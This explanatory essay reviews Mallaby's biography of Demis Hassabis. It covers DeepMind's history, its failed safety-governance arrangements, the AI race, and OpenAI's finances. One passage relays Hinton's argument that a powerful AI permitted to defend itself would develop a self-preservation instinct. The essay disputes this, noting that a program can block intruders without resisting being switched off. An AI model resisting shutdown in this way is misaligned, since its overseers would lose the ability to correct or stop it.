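# Sebastian Mallaby on DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and the politics of AI

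## Who is Sebastian Mallaby, and how does The Infinity Machine portray Demis Hassabis?

Sebastian Mallaby is a British journalist and biographer who has spent most of his career writing about financiers for general readers. He worked for The Economist and The Washington Post, and is now a senior fellow in international economics at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. His sixth book, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), is about artificial intelligence and follows Demis Hassabis, the London scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

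In his earlier books, Mallaby also wrote about money and power through the people who have them. *The World's Banker* covers James Wolfensohn's years as president of the World Bank, *More Money Than God* is about hedge funds, and *The Power Law* is about venture capital. *The Man Who Knew*, a biography of former US Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, won the Financial Times business book award in 2016. *The Infinity Machine* won the same award in December 2026, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year* (2026), no other author has won it twice.

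### How Mallaby got the story

Mallaby first noticed Hassabis at technology conferences, where this unintimidating man would walk on stage and talk at length about neuroscience, chemistry, philosophy and the history of film. Mallaby told Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that he pitched the book to Hassabis in early November 2022, thinking of it as a fringe subject that he happened to love. On 30 November a rival company, OpenAI, released ChatGPT, and the subject became the biggest story in business.

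The two men went on to talk for more than thirty hours. They met every month or so, often in a room above a north London pub, according to Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?* Mallaby also interviewed about a hundred other insiders. They included Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who fell out with Hassabis; Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist; and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who now fears for human survival. Mallaby used AI models to brief himself on scientists' papers before interviews, but not to write the book.

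Starting when he did let Mallaby record people's reactions before anyone knew how things would turn out. Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told him that OpenAI and its backer Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn", a line quoted in *Book review*, a long assessment on the online forum LessWrong. Hassabis would probably have put it more smoothly in a retrospective interview.

A biographer who spends thirty hours with a charming man risks being won over. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program, talks in the book about Hassabis's "Jedi-level charisma". Mallaby says his safeguard is to check quotations with the people he writes about, who are generally furious. Confrontations and lawyers follow, and he told The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?* that this stage shows him what someone is really like. Hassabis made him talk to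 a lawyer but was reasonable in the end, and Mallaby is comfortable calling him a good person, which he says he would not do for everyone in the book. This is an odd test of character, because a man may deal fairly with a writer who can damage his reputation and still be hard on a colleague who gets in his way.

### Chess, games and brains

When Hassabis was six, an English chess champion called him the best player of that age he had ever seen. Knowles (2026) writes in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review for The Spectator, that Hassabis's mother was Chinese-Singaporean and his father a Greek Cypriot who sold toys out of a Volkswagen. At ten Hassabis skipped a year of classes to concentrate on chess, and he reached master level by 13. When his father told him to try his best, Hassabis took this to mean pushing himself "to the point just before death". Mallaby calls him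 the most competitive person he has ever met.

Hassabis moved from chess to computers, finishing school at 16 and going to work for Bullfrog, a British games company. There he built an amusement park simulation so detailed that players could decide how much salt went on the food. Before he turned 18, he refused a seven-figure offer and went to Cambridge to study computer science. His teachers there mostly treated intelligence as a matter of logic and thought a machine could reason if it were given enough rules. Hassabis doubted it. He pointed out to Mallaby that people speak ungrammatically all the time and others still understand them. He suspected that much of thinking is induction, in which people form a rough idea of what goes with what after seeing many examples.

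Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* mattered a good deal to Hassabis at this stage, though what he took from it is a little unclear. Mallaby told Ferriss that it persuaded Hassabis computers would one day do whatever brains can do. In UXM's podcast transcript *Inside the Infinity Machine*, the lesson is the limits of logic. The two ideas are compatible. Mallaby admits that he got stuck about 150 pages into the book.

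After Cambridge, Hassabis started a games studio, Elixir, which failed because it was too ambitious for the computers of the day. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience. He wanted to know whether people replay a memory like a film or rebuild it each time from fragments, and he firmly concluded that they rebuild it. If so, remembering should have something in common with imagining. His experiments suggested that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is crucial to both. People with damage there lose some of their capacity to imagine as well as to remember.

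In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Shane Legg, whose doctoral thesis was about defining machine intelligence. At the time no AI system could reliably recognise a photograph of a cat, but they aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans can do.

Mallaby portrays Hassabis's reason for wanting AGI as close to religious. Hassabis reads scientific papers from ten at night until four in the morning, and says that reality is "screaming at me" to understand it. He thinks Newton and Feynman never got to the bottom of things, so he wants to build a mind that could help him do better. Before one of their first dinners, he had Mallaby read *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a gifted boy who saves humanity from aliens. Mallaby wondered whether Hassabis could really see himself that way and, if he did,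 why he would tell his biographer. At dinner Hassabis said he did. He had also given his wife the novel so that she would understand him better.

The LessWrong *Book review* identifies a tension that Mallaby doesn't explore. A pure scientist follows curiosity wherever it goes, while Ender gives up everything for one job. The reviewer thinks Hassabis has tried to be both and suffered for it. Mallaby's own evidence gives this view some support, since Hassabis would muse about retiring to Princeton to think, then say no when asked if he would really leave the race.

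### What London got out of it

Hassabis also refused to move to California, even though most of the money was there. Mallaby presents him as an outsider who takes Silicon Valley's money while complaining about its culture. When a journalist at a San Francisco gathering of AI believers asked if he was a "singularitarian", someone who expects runaway machine progress, Hassabis replied that it felt a bit Californian.

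Mallaby defends DeepMind's $650 million sale to Google, which people in London often tell him was a national tragedy. He calls the deal a "cunning British trick" for getting American money into London, and told Ferriss that Google put close to $10 billion into DeepMind's research over the following decade. The talent stayed, and former DeepMind staff are now raising billions for new companies nearby.

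Digitopoly's *Book review*, written for the magazine IEEE Micro, takes a gloomier view of the same events. London is one of the world's great financial centres, yet hardly anyone there was able and willing to fund an expensive, peculiar idea. Other British companies may never have started for the same reason. Mallaby would partly agree, since he wants Britain to stop making people wait months between jobs, and universities to demand smaller stakes in their researchers' start-ups. But his defence of the sale counts what Google paid in and leaves out what it owns as a result, including its main AI models.

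### Atari, Go and proteins

DeepMind's first successes were in games, which suited both Hassabis's background and the company's method, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually does more of whatever earns a reward. In a game, the score provides the reward, and a program can play millions of rounds without breaking anything.

The first of these systems played Atari video games such as Pong and Breakout. DeepMind combined reinforcement learning with deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on many examples. The network took in the pixels on the screen and, without being programmed with the rules of each game, estimated which joystick move would lead to the most points. Mallaby sees the success of the same approach on many games as an early, very modest sign that a machine could learn in a general way.

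Go was much harder. On a board of 19 by 19 lines, the first player has 361 choices and the second 360, and after four moves there are nearly 17 billion possible sequences, so no computer can check every possible game. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games what a plausible move looks like. There weren't enough good games on record to make it a champion, so it played against itself and used those games as new training data. A second network judged who was ahead, so the program didn't have to play every line out to the end. In 2016, in Seoul, it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol.

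The match gave Mallaby the title of his book. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 655* (2026), he explains that Go and protein folding both involve a nearly infinite number of possibilities, which AI could navigate. Elsewhere he explains the title slightly differently, saying that induction needs a nearly infinite number of examples, because someone who watches ten New Yorkers in the morning may conclude that all humans drink coffee. The match also shaped his view of Hassabis, who told him he couldn't celebrate because, as a former chess player, he knew how losing felt. Mallaby concluded that Hassabis is both excited and frightened by technology, as most people are, but feels both more strongly.

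One of DeepMind's unsuccessful projects was Gaia, a simulated wilderness it built around 2017 on the theory that human intelligence had grown out of dealing with messy nature. The company imagined showing events in Gaia on a whole wall of its new offices. Programs had to pick apples or find a path through the woods, and they mostly failed. A program that fails ten million times in a row never gets a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Mallaby blames the computers of the time and thinks the idea may yet work.

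AlphaFold succeeded in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Working out one shape in a laboratory is slow, and for fifty years biologists had hoped to predict it from the chain alone. Mallaby reckons that the number of possible folds has 130 more zeros than the number of permutations in Go. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures built up by scientists over decades. The system learned to infer shape from sequence, using related proteins from other species as clues. The company eventually gave away some 200 million predictions, according to *John Jumper* (2025), a summary of a talk by the scientist who led the project.

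Just after AlphaGo's victory, on a Seoul street at midnight, Hassabis announced that protein folding was within reach. Mallaby emphasizes that Hassabis was free to choose what to work on. He picked what Mallaby calls "AI with a smiley face painted on it", though a different leader might have picked something more lucrative or nastier.

### Why DeepMind underrated language

Meanwhile OpenAI was working on large language models, systems that learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. It released its first GPT model in 2018 and a second in 2019. Hassabis was unimpressed because he thought real intelligence needed some contact with the physical world. A system that links the word "cat" to other words, or even to pictures of cats, has only linked symbols to other symbols.

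GPT-3 changed Hassabis's mind in 2020, because its answers were too good to dismiss as regurgitation. He reasoned that the people who wrote the internet's text live in the physical world, so their writing already contains a good deal of information about gravity and falling over. He told Mallaby that the range of human experience had turned out to be smaller than he thought.

Snobbery also played a part. In the book, Hassabis and his colleagues disparage OpenAI's work as mere brute-force engineering, and the LessWrong *Book review* concludes that DeepMind fell behind because it underestimated how much making models bigger improves them. Sutskever did not share this disdain. He read Google's own 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on the day it appeared, and ran down the corridor to tell a colleague to drop everything and build on it.

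By late 2022 DeepMind and other labs had chatbots they could have released, but they held back, partly because the systems made things up. ChatGPT made things up too, but OpenAI released it and gained a famous brand and a long head start. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and in 2023 merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's AI group in California. The two teams had been rivals, didn't much like each other, and worked eight time zones apart. Mallaby says any business school professor would have predicted that the merger would fail.

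By late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 was beating OpenAI's models on public leaderboards. Mallaby credits Hassabis for imposing a games-industry practice, the small "strike team" that takes orders from above, on the more loosely run teams in California. That's plausible, though Google also had more money and more chips than almost anyone.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in a restructuring that followed model delays and prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the unit. Pichai gave a more positive account, saying that the change will speed up progress and that Gemini has more than 950 million monthly users (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*). These events complicate the book's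 story, but it came out too early to cover them. Its last full chapter is called "Comeback, and beyond".

### What the critics made of it

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Penguin's page for *The Infinity Machine* quotes John Thornhill of the Financial Times, who thinks it is the most insightful portrait of Hassabis so far, and Tom Whipple of The Times, who enjoyed the science. Publishers choose flattering quotes, but some of the harsher critics agree with both Thornhill and Whipple.

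Knowles likes the life story but not the hype. On the first page Mallaby ranks AI as the most profound change since humans acquired abstract thought some 70,000 years ago, and the rest of the book contains a great deal about God. Mallaby has defended both the grand claims and the religious language in interviews. He says people who work on AI use religious language themselves because the subject is so hard to think about; Sutskever once burned an effigy of a malign AI in front of his fellow scientists. In Faster, Please!'s *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby*, he stands by his claims about the speed of progress and says the best models are already smarter than he is on any topic he raises. He concedes more on how quickly businesses will put AI to use, where he has a lot of sympathy with sceptical economists. Digitopoly finds this subject missing from the book, which has little on how discoveries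 made their way into Google's products.

The more damaging charge is that the book is unfair. Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain, in The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, write that Mallaby's admiration for Hassabis "sometimes tips into advocacy". Suleyman's account of leaving DeepMind differs sharply from the book's, and they feel Mallaby had already made up his mind. They also find little about the writers and artists whose work trained these systems, or about the workers who review what the models produce. Mallaby's story about lawyers and quotations may show that he reported Hassabis accurately, but it doesn't really answer this charge, because a writer can quote everyone correctly and still take sides.

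### How much can one person steer?

Mallaby's larger argument is that competition limits how much any individual can do. Until 2022, he says, Hassabis was so clearly ahead that he could choose what to work on. After ChatGPT, every lab had to build a chatbot, which left much less room for choice. Mallaby told Brunswick Review in the spring that if Hassabis resigned tomorrow and went to Princeton, somebody else would run Google DeepMind and the world would be no safer. He pointed to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who refused to let the Pentagon use the company's technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it would go to another lab.

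Greenspan had studied bubbles since his doctoral thesis and understood them better than most of his critics, Mallaby says, but the 2008 crash still came. Mallaby finds such cases more interesting than ones where fools were in charge. Hassabis, too, knows what could go wrong and is going ahead. But Greenspan ran the Federal Reserve for more than eighteen years, and many economists think he could have used that position to do more. A person's failure to stop a danger they understood doesn't prove that nobody in their position could have stopped it.

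The LessWrong *Book review* makes a related objection using the book's own material. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable, yet he describes Elon Musk helping to found OpenAI while still bitter that DeepMind had turned down his offer to buy it, and reports that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. These episodes are poor evidence of inevitability, and suggest instead that a few people had a great deal of influence right up to the end of 2022 and used it badly.

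Mallaby's claim looks stronger for the period since then, when a lab that holds back mostly loses customers to others. But he told The Progress Network that each company can still decide how its model behaves, and that he expects the differences to grow. His examples were Anthropic, which wants its AI to be polite and safe, and Musk, who wants his not to be woke.

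## Why, in Mallaby's account, did DeepMind's plans for safe AI fail?

DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI even though they thought it could be catastrophic. Hassabis and Shane Legg first met at a lecture on AI safety. Mallaby told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that he was stunned to find the same pattern at one lab after another. Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI in 2015 as a safer alternative to DeepMind. Some OpenAI staff later left to start Anthropic because they didn't think OpenAI was safe enough. Musk, who had been talking about his terror of AI since at least 2012, eventually started his own lab.

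Mallaby sees these people as an exaggerated version of everyone else. Technology both excites and scares humans, he argues, and if they had never taken the risk they would still be living in caves. That may explain how Hassabis can feel both excited and scared, but it does little to justify what he did, because a lab that builds something dangerous takes the risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Mallaby also noticed that people smiled or even laughed while lecturing on human annihilation, and he thinks they did so because the idea feels absurd.

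Mallaby used to find the danger easier to dismiss because he assumed that clever machines wouldn't try to dominate people, since evolution had never given them a survival instinct. Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind. Hinton argued that people worried about cyberattacks on a powerful AI will let it defend itself, because humans are too slow to fight off the attacks, and that the AI will then have something like an instinct for self-preservation. Mallaby found this convincing, but the argument has a gap, because a program can block intruders without resisting when its owner switches it off.

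Hassabis also takes the risk seriously. In 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But according to Knowledge's *Demis Hassabis*, he thinks a worldwide pause would be very hard to enforce.

### One careful lab

The founders' plan seemed reasonable in 2010 because they believed a single lab, or singleton, would develop AGI on behalf of all humanity. With no rival close behind, it could go slowly and test each system two or three times before releasing it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a podcast interview from June 2026, Mallaby finds this idea understandable for its time, when AI could do so little that progress hardly seemed threatening. But he also thinks people could have predicted that several labs would race.

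In Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese AI worker's retelling of the biography and a documentary, Hassabis describes DeepMind to Musk as a Manhattan Project with himself as its Oppenheimer. The comparison is awkward for a safety plan. The Manhattan Project's scientists hurried because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after theirs. The scientists also worked for a government, which decided what to do with the weapon.

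Another problem with the theory is that a lab must get far ahead before it can slow down without being overtaken, so a singleton has to start by racing. This probably suited someone as competitive as Hassabis.

Hassabis's co-founders worried about different things. Legg worried most about what a superintelligent machine might do. In a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered virus. Mustafa Suleyman, who had helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, was more interested in what AI would do to society. This difference mattered when DeepMind later had to say what its safety rules were for, because a board that can spot a dangerous machine may not know what to do about unemployment.

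### Looking for the right owner

The founders first needed investors who would accept a company with no product. Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire, funded an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there. 1843's *DeepMind and Google* calls the lecture an alibi, since all he needed was a minute with Thiel. Thiel invested $2.3 million for nearly half of the company, according to Huxiu.

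Thiel liked to back ideas that other investors didn't, and he didn't believe in AGI. He hesitated to invest more after 2012, when AI was becoming fashionable, and this disappointed Hassabis. Thiel also had doubts about DeepMind's location. He compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, according to the *Book review* on the newsletter AI Book Review.

Through Thiel, Hassabis met Musk, who invested $5 million. Musk cared more about safety than Thiel did and wanted AI to be in responsible hands. In 2013 DeepMind raised another $25 million, more than half of it from Solina Chau, who invests for the Hong Kong tycoon Li Ka-shing. If the plan was to rely on sympathetic shareholders, its weakness was that they could stop funding the company. Hassabis got tired of repeatedly proving DeepMind's value to them.

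In 2012 DeepMind bid $10 million for a tiny company that Hinton had set up with two of his students, including Ilya Sutskever, but Google won the auction with $44 million. The singleton theory was already in trouble, because DeepMind had a much richer rival that was hiring the best people in the field. Joining Google was one way to deal with that.

Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in January 2014. DeepMind would stay in London with a degree of independence and get the computing power it needed. Hassabis also wanted an independent board, rather than directors interested in profit, to have the final say on the release of its AI. Time magazine reported in 2024 that Google had also promised the founders not to use their technology for military purposes or surveillance.

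These were unusual terms for a company with almost no revenue. Google agreed to them because it badly wanted Hassabis, and he could have said no. Once he had sold, he could still threaten to leave, but Google would keep the company. The LessWrong *Book review* argues that DeepMind could have stayed independent, though with difficulty. OpenAI later raised billions without selling itself outright, but by then investors had seen AlphaGo. In 2013 Hassabis would have had to keep asking people like Thiel for money, with less computing power than Google gave him.

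### The board that met once

Musk chaired the safety board's first meeting in 2015. Mallaby told Mounk that the meeting was a disaster, because Musk was setting up OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. Musk could hardly judge DeepMind's plans neutrally, and DeepMind had good reason not to tell him more about them.

Suleyman warned the meeting that people who lost their jobs to AI would come after its makers with pitchforks. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, told him that he didn't understand economic history and that new jobs would replace the old ones. Mallaby tells this story to show how old the argument about jobs is. The story also suggests that the board would have struggled even with a better chair, since its members didn't agree on what they were supposed to prevent.

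Still, a company can replace a bad chair. Google didn't hold a second meeting, and nobody outside Google could make it do so.

The founders then sought a stronger arrangement through Project Mario, a secret negotiation in which DeepMind spent three years trying to agree with Google on how to govern AI inside a for-profit company. Mallaby obtained leaked documents about the talks. DeepMind wanted independent outsiders to have a say over its technology, but Google refused. The Wall Street Journal had reported part of this story in May 2021, saying that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more autonomy. The founders' requests had included a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use.

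Google's position was understandable, because it was paying for the research and DeepMind was asking it to let people with no money at stake decide what happened to the results. DeepMind's founders could threaten to leave, but they would have lost access to Google's computers, which were a large part of why they had sold the company, and Hassabis stayed.

### The patient records

Like Google, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had to decide how far to trust DeepMind. In 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building an app called Streams to alert doctors when a patient's kidneys were in danger. Suleyman led the company's health work. New Scientist published the agreement in 2016, revealing that DeepMind was getting far more than kidney results, including information about HIV, overdoses and abortions.

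The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken the Data Protection Act. It found that the trust hadn't properly told patients that it would use their records to test an app, and that patients wouldn't have expected this. The trust was legally responsible for the data, but the regulator did not fine it. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the NHS and its rules were.

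tianpan.co lists the scandal among the crises around which Mallaby builds his chapters. By the standards of what the founders feared, it was minor. Streams was meant to save lives and nurses liked it. But the episode is a fair test of the singleton theory, which asks everyone else to trust a small group of clever people with good intentions. DeepMind had such people, and they still took a very large amount of private information without making sure that patients knew.

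DeepMind had set up a panel of outside reviewers for its health work, with a budget and the right to publish what they found. They publicly criticised the company. In 2018 Google announced that it was taking over Streams, and the panel ended. The panel had more freedom than the safety board ever did, but it too needed Google's permission to exist.

### The labs that didn't trust Hassabis

DeepMind helped to create its main competitor by trying to be the only lab. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk also feared that Hassabis might use AGI to become a dictator. DeepMind thought having a single lab would protect the world from a race, but people outside DeepMind had to consider what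 would happen if someone they didn't trust won.

Mallaby calls what followed competitive safety, in which each new lab justified itself by the failings of the one before and made the race more crowded. His opinions of the labs' leaders vary. He told Mounk that many people see Altman as a "slippery opportunist" who will undercut safety principles to win a government contract. He thinks Musk is vain and that most people wouldn't trust him. He thinks Anthropic's Dario Amodei stands out for principle but is such a pure scientist that he underrates how hard it is to put AI to use. He calls Hassabis "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field".

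Those qualities, which Hassabis may well have, don't tell us much about whether his company is safer. A contract with the Pentagon damaged Altman's reputation, and in April 2026 Google signed a similar one, which allows the US military to use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the armed forces to stop using its products.

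OpenAI had also tried to solve the problem that Project Mario had failed to solve, by giving control of the company to a non-profit board with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board sacked Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, a director who had voted to sack Altman, also signed it. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

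Mallaby concludes that the labs tried one safeguard after another and none worked. The OpenAI crisis is some of the best evidence for this. Google never gave DeepMind's board any real power, whereas OpenAI's directors had the legal right to sack the chief executive and used it. They lost because the staff could leave and take the company's value with them. The directors also hurt their case by barely explaining their decision. A better-prepared board might have won, but it would still have faced employees who wanted to keep building, many of whom were about to sell valuable shares.

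### Are the labs really trapped?

Mallaby concludes that no lab can now slow AI progress by stopping on its own. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that if Google stopped all its AI work tomorrow, there would still be lots of progress the day after. Only a government can slow down every lab in a country, and because both the United States and China have powerful labs, the two governments would have to agree.

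This is mostly convincing as an account of the present, but he overstates it when he says that the labs see no upside to making AI safe. He told Mounk, more plausibly, that Google has a selfish reason to pay for some safety research because it doesn't want customers to think its products are dangerous. It has much less reason to pay for protection against harm to everybody else, such as an attack on the water supply. On this view, labs can do a fair amount of good on their own, but governments have to make up the difference.

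Competition doesn't explain the earlier failures well, though. The safety board collapsed in 2015, and Project Mario was over by the spring of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Mallaby thinks Hassabis was fairly free to act as he chose until ChatGPT came out, so Google could have given DeepMind an independent board without falling behind a competitor. It refused because it owned DeepMind and didn't want to share control. Musk's rivalry ruined one meeting, but it didn't force Google to abandon the idea of an independent board.

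DeepMind's plans failed mostly because of who owned it, but the founders chose that owner. They sold because they wanted to reach AGI sooner than they could with money from Thiel and Chau. Knowles describes Hassabis as hoping to build a machine that could take the place people once gave to God, and someone with that hope is unlikely to wait ten years for better terms. He could have resigned when Project Mario failed, as Anthropic's founders resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. Their example is only partly encouraging, because they added another lab to the race, but it shows that DeepMind's founders had choices. At each point, they picked the one that let them keep building.

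Google's promises weakened after that. In February 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the Pentagon deal, and Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal. In May 2026 some of the London staff began trying to form a union, seeking the kind of leverage that the founders had in 2014 and gave up. Nolan writes that Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service.

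### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

Pichai and Hassabis explained Hassabis's move from chief executive to chair in messages to staff on 5 August 2026 (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis will also spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

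DeepMind no longer has a chief executive of its own. Kavukcuoglu, who runs it from California, reports to Pichai as a senior vice president. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving to California and the lab was losing some of its independence. One of them said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

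Mallaby thinks the solution lies with governments, so the new job could be good for safety if it gives Hassabis more time to persuade them. But it looks like a weaker position inside Google. Hassabis says he will advise Kavukcuoglu and work with Pichai on strategy. Neither he nor Pichai mentions any power to stop a release, which Hassabis had wanted an independent board to have in 2014.

Mallaby recorded an interview with the journalist Robert Wright for NonZero Newsletter (2026) two weeks after the announcement. The published list of topics includes whether Hassabis has a messiah complex, but not his change of job. His prediction in the spring that somebody else would step in has more or less come true, since DeepMind kept working on Gemini 4 under Kavukcuoglu.

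## Does Mallaby think the AI boom is a bubble?

Mallaby mostly doesn't think so. In a bubble, investors push prices far above what the businesses can ever earn, and he expects AI to earn a great deal. He makes an exception for OpenAI, which he thinks is spending so far ahead of its income that it could run out of money even if AI proves as useful as its supporters hope. He and his colleague Rebecca Patterson drew this distinction in *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit*, an episode of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast they host.

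Mallaby's worry about losses may seem odd, because he wrote a book about investors who lose money on most of what they buy.

### One winner pays for the rest

*The Power Law* (2022) is a history of venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies that banks won't lend to. Most of these companies fail or never amount to much. The returns follow a power law, meaning that a few investments earn more than all the others together. Mallaby cites the records of Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds. Those funds backed about 7,000 start-ups between 1985 and 2014, and 5% of the money produced 60% of the returns.

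Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty start-ups:

| What happens | Start-ups | Money in | Money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail completely | 12 | $60m | $0 |
| Return the original stake | 5 | $25m | $25m |
| Triple in value | 2 | $10m | $30m |
| Grows fiftyfold | 1 | $5m | $250m |
| Total | 20 | $100m | $305m |

Without its one big winner, the fund would have lost $40 million. With it, the fund triples its money.

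The fund can lose at most $5 million on any start-up, but its potential gain is unlimited, so turning down a winner costs far more than backing a failure. Investors can therefore afford to back strange, risky technology that will probably not work. Thiel's $2.3 million investment in DeepMind was a bet of this kind.

Venture investing gets harder when a lab needs tens of billions of dollars. According to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, OpenAI closed a $110 billion funding round in February 2026 that valued it at $840 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion, and SoftBank and Nvidia $30 billion each. For these investors to make fifty times their money, OpenAI would have to be worth $42 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year. Hardly any investors can afford twenty bets of this size, so they can't count on another company to make up for a failure. Venture capitalists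 also like to invest in stages and stop if a company does badly, which is difficult when a data centre is half-built.

### The case against OpenAI

Mallaby made his case in a New York Times op-ed on 13 January 2026, which Newser's *OpenAI May Be Doomed, but Not the AI Business* (2026) summarised two days later. He first cited studies that together suggest companies are already earning meaningful returns on AI, just a few years after ChatGPT came out. He expects those returns to grow as the models improve and people get better at using them.

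He has since given a less cheerful account of corporate spending. In June he told the Council on Foreign Relations that business leaders had begun looking at their AI bills and asking where the productivity gain was, since they couldn't yet measure one. A company can get useful work out of AI without being able to measure it, but his confidence in January now looks a bit premature.

More than a billion people use generative AI every month, Mallaby wrote in the op-ed, and most of them pay nothing. If one company starts charging, they can easily switch to another's free model. He thinks switching will become harder once AI agents know their users intimately, when leaving one will feel "like a divorce—doable, but unpleasant". AI companies could then make serious money from subscriptions, advertising and shopping.

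The difficulty for AI companies is surviving until then, because they need expensive computing power to answer each question, while earlier software companies could serve an extra customer for very little. OpenAI had raised $40 billion in a single private round, more than any company had ever raised by listing on a stock market, and was still on track to lose billions a year. It had also signalled plans to spend up to $1.4 trillion on data centres. Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses, as Futurism pointed out in its coverage of the op-ed, but OpenAI has no such business.

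Mallaby predicted that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months (by mid-July 2027) and that a richer company such as Microsoft or Amazon would probably absorb it. OpenAI's investors would lose money, and chipmakers and data-centre builders would have to find new customers. Some investors might panic and sell everything connected with AI. Mallaby thinks they would be wrong, because only the "most hype-driven builder" of AI would have failed.

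He repeated the forecast in a later interview, Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, this time calling it a "real chance" and allowing another 18 months. A forecast can't be proved wrong if its deadline keeps moving, so the January version is the one to check.

Two weeks after the op-ed, the economics blogger Noah Smith took up the same possibility in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (Smith, 2026). He recalls that Yahoo led the early internet and Nokia the early mobile phone business, but neither stayed in front. He worries about OpenAI's high running costs and that customers will come to see different companies' models as much the same. Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, also finds that OpenAI has no unique technology and no clear lead.

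Smith raised his concerns with some current and former OpenAI staff, who told him that none of it mattered because OpenAI would be first to AGI. He compares this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. It is also the logic of *The Power Law* taken to an extreme. If the payoff is infinite, any price is worth paying, and an investor can't tell when OpenAI is spending too much.

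A better reply to Mallaby is that OpenAI doesn't need to make a profit by July 2027 as long as investors keep paying its bills. About six weeks after the op-ed, it closed the $110 billion round. The biggest contributor was Amazon, one of the companies Mallaby thought might absorb OpenAI. Amazon may prefer to own only part of OpenAI, since owning all of it would mean covering all of its losses. OpenAI can also scale back its building plans if money gets tight.

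### OpenAI in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, OpenAI has not run out of money and no larger company has absorbed it. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to burn $45 billion this year. If it can spend all of that $130 billion, the money would last almost three years at the current rate. In June, Mallaby said OpenAI was projecting that it would burn $660 billion over five years, which he called "nuts". Even at that pace, about $132 billion a year, the money would last until late 2027. OpenAI will probably outlast Mallaby's deadline, which is still seven months away.

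He was more right about the costs. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that, the loss was $13.5 billion.

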